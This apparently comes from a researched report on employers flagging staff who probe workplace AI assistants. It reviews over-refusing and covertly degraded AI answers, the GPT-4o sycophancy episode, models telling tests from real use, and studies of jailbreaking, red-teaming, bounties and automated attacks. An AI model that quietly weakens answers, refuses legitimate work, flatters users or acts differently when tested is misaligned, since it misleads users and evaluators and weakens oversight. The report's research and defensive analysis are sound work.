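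It is debatable what users gained from these blocks. In Anthropic's own testing, several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Tim Becker, whose complaint PiunikaWeb reported, argues that serious attackers run their own models and that the people blocked are mostly defenders. Alex Stamos, the chief product officer of the security company Corridor, said in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) that government restrictions had made the models harder to use for defense. Anthropic would reply that nobody knows in advance which vulnerability leads to something worse, and that Fable 5 is more capable than the models an attacker could run at home.

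#### Biology and the nearest thing to an error rate

Biologists were the worst affected. Silicon Canals reports that tests by The Verge and Business Insider found Fable 5 passing questions about mitochondria, prions and mRNA vaccines to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported the same switch in Claude Code, even in sessions where the researcher had typed only "Hello".

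Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that it launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" because it could not yet separate medical research from work on a biological weapon precisely enough. The two can require the same steps, as when scientists grow a dangerous pathogen to make a vaccine against it. By then, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, reducing biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

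Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. If it does, then roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that Fable 5 turned away at launch were requests Anthropic was willing to let it answer two months later. The figure reflects one company's decision to be less cautious in the subject where it had been most cautious, so it shouldn't be applied to Copilot prompts at an accounting firm. It does show that a blocked request can be very misleading evidence about the person who made it. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the update.

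Independent testers ran into the same safeguards while measuring the model's performance, a plainly legitimate purpose. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic had a new rule that it would store all the model's traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. This is the clearest case of deterrence in any of the 2026 disputes, because the evaluators did less testing to avoid having it recorded. Their motive differed from the accountant's, since a private test loses its value if the questions leak, and nothing suggests that the evaluators feared punishment. Anthropic says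 it needs the stored data partly to find and reduce false positives.

#### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed another restriction on Fable 5 in the model's 319-page safety document. When the model detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

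An average can be that small even when a few people are affected often. If AI developers of this kind accounted for 0.3% of Fable 5's traffic (the real share isn't public), the restriction would have weakened one in ten of their answers. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, wrote that losing access "in an under the table fashion is appalling". Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

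Anthropic apologized within a day or so and made the restriction visible. In an explanation quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said it had hidden the restriction because "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly "with very few false positives". It warned users to expect more false positives for a while after the change.

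If an employer tells staff exactly what its detector looks for, a thief can use the explanation too, but staff who are told nothing may suspect that it does more than it really does, as Levy's truck drivers did. The Fable 5 restriction seems to have left similar suspicion behind. In *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, Pearl (2026) reports that in late November Pietro Schirano, who has worked as a contractor for Anthropic, accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is running, though it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training.

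Schirano's accusation and Arbus's denial don't settle what happened. Schirano continued his research and built a tool that sends the work to other companies' models.

### When the flag attaches to an account

OpenAI's dispute over Codex is closer to workplace flagging because it involved warnings about users' accounts. According to Vaughan, when the cyber-risk classifier marks a conversation as suspicious, OpenAI may pass the request to a less capable model, or hide the answer and warn the user that the account has been "flagged for potentially high-risk cyber activity".

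Vaughan counts at least ten substantial complaints on GitHub between April and July 2026. The people complaining included some who were maintaining their own code, a developer doing government work, and security staff defending their employers' systems. One user reported that false positives had also blocked the application for verified access, OpenAI's remedy for such errors.

A monitor's error rate can also change overnight. Codex has a program called Guardian that checks what the AI agent is about to do. By Vaughan's account, an update on July 9 made Guardian treat ordinary uploads of code to private storage as data theft, and OpenAI restored the old version on July 13. A programmer with the same habits throughout could have had a clean record before the update and several alarms just after it. Someone reviewing the log months later would need to know about the faulty update to interpret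 those alarms correctly.

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the forum user tanwe says that OpenAI closed their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" while tanwe was recruiting security specialists. They had pasted in candidates' résumés, which contained phrases such as "penetration testing" and "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what tanwe took to be a form letter. After tanwe posted publicly, a staff member moved the matter to a private support ticket and closed the thread.

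This is only tanwe's account, and OpenAI may have had other reasons. But the error tanwe describes is likely. The suspicious words came from other people, and the recruiter had a good reason to handle them all day. Human resources staff, translators and lawyers could run into the same problem at work.

In a more serious case, Anthropic closed the accounts of scientists who used Claude for sensitive biology, without claiming to know what they intended. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a Tom's Guide summary of a New York Times report, describes one who wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can have legitimate purposes. Anthropic acted because the researchers had also got around its geographic restrictions and disguised what their work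 was for.

Anthropic looked beyond the prompt for evidence of intent, as defenders of flagging recommend. Its caution is understandable when the possible harm is an epidemic. Evading the geographic restrictions also broke a rule, whatever the research was for, so these closures are not clear false positives.

Disguising a request is weaker evidence of bad intent when classifiers often mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. If a model has refused a virologist ten times, she has an innocent reason to describe her work more vaguely, but a reviewer may think she is hiding something. The same could happen to an employee who rewords a harmless request several times after Copilot declines it.

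### Fiction writers and game designers

Fiction writers often need an AI to play unpleasant characters. Splunk's rule gives its top score of 4 to any prompt in which "amoral" follows "pretend you are". A scriptwriter who asked Copilot to "pretend you are an amoral banker and turn down the widow's loan" would therefore score 4, more than an employee who asked it to ignore a paragraph. This example shows how the rule could flag a writer, but not how often that happens, especially since the rule is off by default.

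The evidence on game designers is anecdotal. Vaughan lists them among the people whom OpenAI's cyber-risk classifier interrupted, but describes no case. More complaints concern a restriction that Anthropic introduced on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports developers' complaints that the tool blocks commissioned work and offers no exemption. One description of the restriction was "a blanket category rule against 'games'". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* adds that users say Claude Opus 5.5 also blocks reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it was built).

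Anthropic intended its classifier to stop developers from rebuilding existing games. If a developer's client owns the original, the classifier also blocks copying that the owner has authorized, and better detection wouldn't help because the contract isn't in the prompt. These developers at least know that Claude Code has refused them, so they can complain, as they have, or use another tool. If the scriptwriter's employer ran Splunk's rule, Copilot might well write the banker's lines for him, and he would have no way of knowing that his risk score had gone up by 20.

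## How much informal probing contributes to finding AI failures

A flag that discourages the accountant from testing the assistant harms her employer only if her test would have revealed a fault that nobody else was about to find. The company can also assign staff to test the assistant, and the provider can invite the public to an organized exercise, pay outsiders for the faults they find, or use software to attack the model automatically. Researchers have published results on all of these methods, mostly for public chatbots and other consumer products.

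### What users found after companies had tested

A researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself with a Black colleague, and Twitter automatically cropped it to show only Madland. He posted about the cropping, and other users joined him in testing whether the software preferred white faces. They shared evidence for and against the pattern and built on one another's results. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

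*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects a dozen or so cases like this one. It also describes a team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software was labeling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

Shen and colleagues argue that professional testers miss such faults when they lack the relevant background, or when people use a system in ways nobody foresaw. The accountant has relevant background because she knows which payroll files exist and who should be able to open them, while an outside tester would have to ask.

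These cases show that users can find failures that a company's own tests miss, but not how often this happens, because Shen and colleagues picked episodes in which users had found something. Some of the users were also not typical. Madland was a researcher, and the man who noticed that Google Photos had labeled his Black friends as gorillas was a programmer. Not every case ended in a fix, which Shen and colleagues describe as the ideal last stage of an audit, though an audit may stop earlier.

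Users may be best at finding AI failures in groups, when people with varied experience compare notes. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes early research on how to involve users in this way. An employee can't post confidential material, such as her company's salary files, on Twitter for others to discuss. She could ask colleagues to try the same prompt, but then they would risk being flagged too.

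### People who probe for fun

In late 2022, people were publishing failures of new chatbots within hours of each major release. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews held in December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who looked for such failures. They included research scientists, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Many said curiosity or play was a major motive, and some hoped to make the models safer. One said that when she was after something weird but not offensive, she would call it "analyzing, probing, experimenting, just a whole bag of words like that".

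By their own account, none of the interviewees wanted to do harm. But Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to confess to anything illegal, and they recruited the people who posted most in public and others whom those people recommended. The interviews therefore cover people who share their findings openly, and can't be used to estimate what proportion of all informal probers mean well.

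The findings reached AI companies without any formal process. A few prolific users kept public collections of jailbreaks, and developers consulted these because they urgently needed help fixing weaknesses. Inie and colleagues didn't set out to count how many jailbreaks were new to the developers or how many they fixed.

#### What the chat logs contain

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and two other universities, has better figures on novelty. The researchers took 16,854 apparent jailbreak attempts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Nobody had instructed these users to attack anything. With help from GPT-4, the researchers identified 105,438 uses of a jailbreak tactic and grouped them into 5,688 clusters, an average of about 19 uses per cluster.

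That is a lot of repetition, but the two collections also differed more than one might expect. One contained 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903. If the grouping worked the same way throughout, the number that appeared in both is

2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688 = 741

Most of the tactics in each collection were missing from the other, which suggests that a third collection would have added many more. The true number of distinct tactics is probably smaller than the count, because the software grouped tactics by GPT-4's descriptions of them and may have counted one idea several times. Several tactics can also exploit the same weakness in a model.

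The researchers found tactics that nobody had systematically documented and used them to build a public set of 262,000 example prompts and responses for safety training. Models trained on it resisted jailbreaks better without refusing too many harmless requests, partly because the set includes harmless requests that look like attacks. This benefits people such as an employee who asks Copilot to ignore a paragraph.

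None of the users in the logs had to report anything because their prompts were already on record. A defender of flagging could fairly argue that logging preserved these discoveries. An employer's logs could do the same if someone checks them for faults in the assistant as well as for risky employees.

### Organized public exercises

The AI Village, a community at the DEF CON hacking conference, held public exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which attendees tried to make language models fail. The published data from 2023 contain little information about what attendees found. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) use 6,399 conversations from 2023 in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They read a sample of conversations from both DEF CON exercises and from a website where people shared ChatGPT conversations. In most of the sample,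 people were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out the model, probably as preparation, rather than attempting a jailbreak.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of the 2024 exercise. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports of behavior that contradicted its documentation. The judges, who included staff from the institute, paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. They sent most reports back at the first stage of review as insignificant, most often because the report gave an example of a type of failure they already knew about.

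Partway through the first day, the judges began offering $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for proof of a systematic failure. By evening they had received so many single jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them. This frustrated one security engineer who had been relying on those payments, but after several conversations with the judges he produced more systematic evidence, and he left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. Flagging an employee for a clumsy first test discourages her instead.

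A policy researcher asked OLMo for legal advice, and the model gave it without a jailbreak, sometimes with invented details. The institute had ruled out that use in a document the participants hadn't seen. The judges changed the model card, a public document that describes a model's purpose and limits, to exclude legal advice.

Participants also found jailbreaks that the institute's safety program hadn't accounted for, though McGregor and colleagues don't say how many. While processing the reports, the judges discovered that OLMo's safety filter was running with a more permissive setting than they had expected. This is the closest match to what the accountant is looking for, because the fault was in how somebody had set up the system. The documented fixes were changes to the model card, and McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve the next versions of the model and filter.

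### Bounties

Bounty programs pay for faults that meet a published description. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long challenge to get its model Claude to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The top prize of $20,000 was for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that worked on all eight levels of the challenge. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

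The challenge was meant to measure how well the defenses held, so a low yield was partly the intended result. One universal jailbreak is also a serious finding when the subject is weapons. Anthropic has since tried to find such flaws early enough to fix them before release. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly.

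Some of this work has become less visible. According to *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026), the company turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The secrecy makes sense for biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from counting the failures the program finds.

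Neither company paid for unexpected kinds of failure in these programs, so a participant who noticed that the model flattered people or gave bad legal advice would have earned nothing.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. Users complained (*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI). By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on April 28 it began restoring the old version.

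Ordinary users deserve only part of the credit in this episode. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that some of its expert testers had already felt the model was slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI went with those users over its own testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It also suspects that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem.

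A few employees noticed the fault first, and a sample of the public preferred the faulty version. The people who complained after the launch had mostly been using ChatGPT for their own purposes, not trying to make it break a rule, so there was nothing for a jailbreak detector to flag. The episode is good evidence that ordinary use reveals faults and that companies should take seriously impressions they can't measure, but it is weak evidence for the value of the deliberate probing that flagging discourages.

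OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to add tests for sycophancy. Before then, it had no such tests and hadn't told its testers to look for sycophancy.

### Whether assigned testers look where informal users do

If testers mostly find what their instructions point them toward, people without instructions might be worth having even when they are less skilled. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether instructions have this effect. It reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Some instructions asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories.

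The researchers then ran an experiment in which AI models did all the attacking. They took five sets of instructions that organizations had written for human testers and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. AI models wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried each attack on five models, for 22,500 attempts in all.

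Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Both results could reflect other differences among the five original sets of instructions, because each original either had the feature in every version or lacked it in every version. The level of detail, which the researchers did control, mattered less. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle ones and 17.3% with the most specific.

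The harm named in the instructions affected an attack's odds of success nearly as much as the model under attack did. A typical change of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". OpenAI's experience with sycophancy fits that conclusion well.

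The experiment doesn't show that informal users would have looked in better places, because it had no human participants and every attacker had instructions. The 2024 DEF CON exercise offers a little evidence, because the organizers gave participants very little direction. Most of them still went straight for the model's safety filter, as McGregor and colleagues expected of a hacking conference. The legal-advice problem came from someone with a background in policy. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that a company gets a wider search by having different kinds of people test its AI, and that removing the instructions may not be enough. An office already has people with different backgrounds, such as accountants, recruiters and scriptwriters.

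### How far automated testing replaces people

Software now does very well on problems that somebody has already defined. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 challenges on Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. The challenges include getting a model to reveal protected information. People solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand. Manual work was faster, however, on some challenges that called for creative reasoning.

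Part of that gap may come from skill, since people who can write an attack program probably already know more about the subject. Someone had also designed each challenge and decided what counted as solving it, so the study measures how well people reach a known goal rather than how well they notice problems nobody had thought of.

More recent systems score even higher. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had an AI model design and improve its own attack systems without human help. These systems succeeded on 96% to 100% of the requests in a standard test set for three small open models, and on 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. *AgenticRed* also had the software search for more varied attacks, so people aren't the only source of variety, but the harmful requests themselves still came from an existing list.

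The accountant's test could be automated too, but only after someone thinks to ask whether the assistant reveals salaries. A script can then ask the same thing in a hundred ways after every update, more reliably than she would. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for this kind of division of labor, in which software supports human judgment instead of replacing it, and notes that the field has no standard measure of success.

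That lack of a standard matters because the measured success rate of attacks can depend on the evaluator. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated evaluators judge the same 1,040 answers from two models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they also reviewed, 66 reported a success rate, but only 11 measured how varied the attacks were.

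Testing before release has another weakness, whether people or software do the testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. An employee's work with real files is very different from a staged test, although a model might also recognize an obvious probe from her.

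| Source | Who takes part | What they found | How many findings were new | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal users | Anyone using the system, plus enthusiasts | Biased cropping and captions; 5,688 clusters of jailbreak tactics | Some tactics nobody had documented, no count | Safety-training data; complaints before the GPT-4o rollback |
| Public exercise (DEF CON 2024) | 495 conference attendees | 200 reports | Some jailbreaks, no count; most reports failed the first review | A changed model card |
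| Bounty (Anthropic, February 2025) | 339 researchers | Four paid teams, one universal jailbreak | No count | $55,000 in rewards |
| Automated red-teaming | Software, with people choosing the targets | Success on 96–100% of preset requests in AgenticRed | Success rates don't measure this | Results that developers can use in training |

### The case that most informal probing adds little

Defenders of flagging might argue that a few good finds don't justify the enormous number of useless attempts. The largest body of evidence for this comes from Creo and colleagues, who assembled 2.2 million conversations with chatbots and classed about 5% as jailbreak attempts, a third of them successful. The jailbreak attempts barely differed from ordinary chat on a dozen measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Users' attempts also didn't become more complex over time in the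 collection that covered the longest period, and Creo and colleagues describe users as "stuck".

This makes it less likely that crowds of casual users are inventing increasingly sophisticated attacks. But a simple prompt can expose a serious fault, which is arguably worse because anyone could type the prompt. The study also used toxic language to identify jailbreaks, regardless of the user's intent, so someone who swore at the chatbot could count as an attacker while the accountant's polite question about salaries could count as normal conversation. Neither this study nor the other research here can show how many informal probers are malicious.

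On Crucible, under 2% of attempts succeeded, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. But users eventually solved almost half of the challenges they took on because they kept trying. The typical user made 18 attempts, and the busiest made 37,698. At work, such persistence could raise a tester's risk score.

#### What repetition does to the value of a test

The hypothetical company with fifty well-meaning testers shows why it matters whether their findings are new. Flagging deters twenty-five of them, and a missed fault costs $100,000. The earlier estimate of the damage treated every successful test as the discovery of a separate fault. Suppose instead that the assistant has one serious fault and each tester has the same independent chance, p, of finding it. The chance that at least one of n testers does so is

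1 − (1 − p)^n

If each tester has a one in fifty chance of finding the fault, fifty testers have a 64% chance of finding it between them, and twenty-five have a 40% chance. Losing half the testers then costs about $24,000 on average, compared with $50,000 in the earlier estimate. If each tester's chance is one in ten, losing half of them lowers the combined chance only from 99% to 93%, and the average cost is about $7,000, compared with $250,000 in the earlier estimate.

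A higher success rate made flagging look worse when testers were assumed to find separate faults, but it makes flagging look better if there is only one fault to find, because the remaining testers will probably find it anyway. The truth must lie between these extremes. At DEF CON, the most common reason for rejecting a report was that it showed a known type of failure, which suggests that testers tend to find the same faults. The small overlap between the two collections of chat logs suggests that they tend to find different ones.

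Repeating someone else's test can be useful. The Twitter users who repeated a test with different photographs helped establish whether a single bad crop was part of a pattern. If one employee finds a fault but is afraid to report it, another who repeats the test could still find and report it.

### Why famous discoveries overstate the yield

People remember the cropped photograph and the flattering chatbot, but nobody records the times users tried something and learned nothing. A count of famous cases also leaves out how many people were looking. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in a million recognized a fault and complained, OpenAI would hear from 500 people, while a company with 200 employees would most likely hear from nobody.

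Some discoveries also prove less serious when experts examine them. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had outsiders test it for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. Within a day or two of the launch, several people claimed to have broken it, including an informal tester known as Pliny. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the company said it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous material. Getting a model to answer a request it first refused is easier than defeating the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects.

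At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the White House's own report of a Fable jailbreak. She told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" for people defending their systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic still built a classifier against the Amazon technique, so a finding can lead to a fix even when experts disagree about whether it was a fault.

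Anthropic has acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It published a proposed scale and opened a HackerOne program where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Until developers adopt a shared scale, counts of jailbreaks will combine trivial and dangerous ones.

### What nobody has measured about employees

No study described here isolates what employees contribute when they test the AI tools they use at work. Some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees worked for Microsoft or Google, but the study covered attacks on language models in general, not on their employers' internal assistants. Crucible's users practiced on artificial challenges. The chat logs came from public services, and the OpenAI staff who had doubts about GPT-4o were employed to test it.

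Those results don't apply directly to the accountant, because she could find two kinds of fault. One is a weakness in the model, which every customer shares. Microsoft, bounty hunters, automated tools and millions of other users could all find that, so her employer loses little if she doesn't try. The other is a mistake in how her company set up the assistant, such as a salary folder that the whole staff can open. Outsiders can't see that folder, so only the company's staff and any testers it hires can find out that the assistant will read from it. The IT department may not know that the folder matters until someone in accounts points it out.

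## What workplace law allows, requires and protects

Suppose the accountant does run her test. Her employer logs every prompt, its software flags hers as a suspected jailbreak, and a manager gives her a formal warning. She could object that the company shouldn't have read the prompt, that it shouldn't have punished her for it, or that it punished her for trying to report a fault. Different laws cover each objection, and her chances depend heavily on where she works.

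In most of the United States, an employer may discipline or dismiss someone for almost any reason unless a particular law or contract forbids it, so an employee who objects has to find one that does. In most of Europe, the employer has to justify both the monitoring and any dismissal that follows from it.

### Reading prompts in the United States

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intentionally intercepting electronic communications. DBL Lawyers' *Workplace Monitoring Laws* (2026) explains that two exceptions permit most workplace monitoring. An employer can monitor communications on equipment it provides, in the ordinary course of business, if it has a legitimate purpose. It can also monitor a communication if at least one party consents. Employees commonly consent by signing the company's IT policy or clicking past a notice on the login screen.

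*Miscellaneous Privacy Protections*, a chapter in a legal reference work, contrasts two rulings on the ordinary-business exception. In 2000, a federal appeals court found no violation by an alarm company that monitored its calls 24 hours a day. In 1995, another court refused to apply the exception to a woman who had recorded her former husband's calls to check on a funeral business and on his possible affairs. A company that logs everyone's prompts to protect its data is much more like the alarm company.

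The ban on interception may not apply. The U.S. Code defines "intercept" as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, and courts have generally taken this to mean acquiring them while the communication is being sent. Microsoft keeps the text of prompts in the user's mailbox, so a reviewer who opens it there is reading a stored message. A separate part of the 1986 act governs stored messages, and it exempts the service provider, which can include an employer that runs its own system.

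Some states also require employers to tell employees about monitoring. New York's law covers private employers that monitor "internet access or usage" (Justia, *Employers Engaged in Electronic Monitoring; Prior Notice Required*, 2021), which would normally include prompts to a cloud-based AI assistant. Employers must notify people when they hire them, get a written or electronic acknowledgment, and post the notice where staff can see it. The maximum penalty for a first offense is $500 (Purushotham, *New Law Requires Private Employers in New York to Notify Employees*, 2022). Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

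Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law* describes an exception for processes that manage the type or volume of internet use, do not target a particular person, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A filter that blocks jailbreaks for everyone might qualify, but software that counts a prompt toward a named employee's risk score probably would not.

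An employer can comply with New York's notice requirement by warning staff that it may monitor their electronic communications at any time and by any lawful means, without mentioning AI, jailbreaks or risk scores. The accountant would learn that someone may be watching, but not what they are looking for or what might happen to her. Levy found that this kind of ambiguity led truck drivers to imagine more surveillance than there was.

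### When employees test an AI tool together

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, unionized or not, when they act together over pay or working conditions, but it doesn't cover managers and supervisors. If the accountant tests the assistant on her own because she is worried about data security, the act is unlikely to protect her. She has a better claim if she and two colleagues suspect that the whole company can read their salaries, agree to check, and plan to raise it with management together.

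Even then, they could lose the protection because of how they check. The act generally allows employees to tell one another what they earn, but the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, has in some cases refused to protect people who took confidential pay records. A prompt that gets the assistant to open a salary file could look like taking records. The group would be more likely to stay protected if it tested a tool that affects its members directly, such as one that assigns shifts, by asking about their own schedules.

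The act also limits the rules an employer can write. Under the test the Board adopted in the 2023 case Stericycle, a work rule is presumptively unlawful if it has "a reasonable tendency to chill employees" from using their rights, according to CalChamber's *Balancing of Protected Rights and Employer Justifications*. The Board reads the rule from the position of a reasonable employee who depends on the employer for a living. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not serve.

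Under this test, a ban on "testing or discussing faults in company AI tools" would be hard to defend, because it could stop employees from discussing a tool that sets their hours or pay. A ban on using the assistant to open other people's personnel files would be easier to defend. NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules* explains that the earlier standard had allowed overly broad rules that discouraged employees from exercising their rights. Unlike the federal privacy statute, this part of US labor law deals directly with deterrence, but only when employees are deterred from acting together over working conditions.

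The Stericycle test may not last. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, is asking the Board to overturn it in a case against Honeywell. In a memo of August 26, 2026, she told regional offices to keep applying existing Board law in the meantime.

A union contract can restrict monitoring more than any of these laws do. In May 2026, the NewsGuild of New York accused The New York Times of using AI to monitor the performance of its unionized tech workers. The union filed two grievances under its contract and a charge under federal labor law (NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026)). That dispute is about monitoring performance, but a union could also negotiate rules for flagged prompts.

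### California's limits on automated discipline

California's legislature has passed rules on what employers do after software identifies an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. On September 30, 2026, he signed a new version, the No Robo Bosses Act, in a package that also limits workplace surveillance (Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

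The act takes effect on July 1, 2027, so it would not help the accountant if her employer disciplined her in December 2026. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that once the act is in effect, employers cannot discipline or dismiss workers based solely on an automated decision system. A person must review and corroborate any decision based mainly on such a system. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, adds that employees will have the right to know whether their employer used AI to discipline them and to ask for the data behind the decision.

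These rules would help someone whose harmless prompt the classifier misread. If an employee had asked Copilot to ignore the second paragraph of an email, a reviewer could see the mistake immediately. The rules would do less for the accountant, because a reviewer who opened her prompt would find that she had tried to get around the assistant's rules, and could confirm the flag without asking why she did it.

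The right to see the data would at least let the accountant find out about her risk score, but only after the company had disciplined her. It is also unclear whether an automatic block on Copilot counts as discipline. A manager might call it a security setting, but an employee who needs Copilot to do her job would experience it as punishment.

### The Bărbulescu factors

A European court would start from the principle that employees keep their right to a private life at work. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer had told him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions, and its rules banned personal use of company equipment. In July 2007, the company recorded his messages for about a week and accused him of breaking the ban. He replied that he had used the account only for work. The company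 then showed him a 45-page transcript of his messages to his fiancée and brother, some of them intimate, and later dismissed him.

The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and a smaller panel of the European Court agreed with them in 2016. The Court's Grand Chamber reversed that decision. It held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero" and listed six factors for national courts to consider.

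The Court's protection probably extends to the accountant even though she wrote to a machine rather than to her fiancé. The Court has also protected information that employers gather by monitoring internet use, and employees may well put personal matters into their prompts. If she is protected, the six factors apply to her as follows.

**Notice.** The employer should explain the monitoring clearly and in advance. Bărbulescu knew about the ban on personal use, but apparently did not know that the company might read his messages. A general warning about IT monitoring may therefore not be enough for the accountant's employer. An employer whose notice described only scores and alerts would also have needed to update it once Microsoft let analysts read flagged exchanges with AI.

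**Extent.** Courts should distinguish between monitoring the flow of communications and reading their content, and consider how much the employer monitors, for how long, and how many people see the results. The accountant's employer logs everything indefinitely, which counts against it. Its position would be stronger if it let a few reviewers open only flagged prompts, with employees' names replaced by pseudonyms. Reviewing every prompt would be much harder to defend.

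An employer needs a stronger reason to read messages than to log that someone sent them. A Romanian court had mentioned damage to IT systems, legal liability and leaked trade secrets, but the European Court called these risks theoretical because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had caused any of them. The accountant has a weaker case than he did because she did try to make the assistant disclose confidential data. Even though she meant well, her employer has a real reason to open the prompt.

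The availability of less intrusive methods is probably her best argument. If the company can keep the assistant out of the salary folder, it has less need to read anybody's prompts to protect that folder. The employer could answer that it can't lock a folder it doesn't know is open. That is true, but the accountant's test is useful because it can show the employer that the folder is open.

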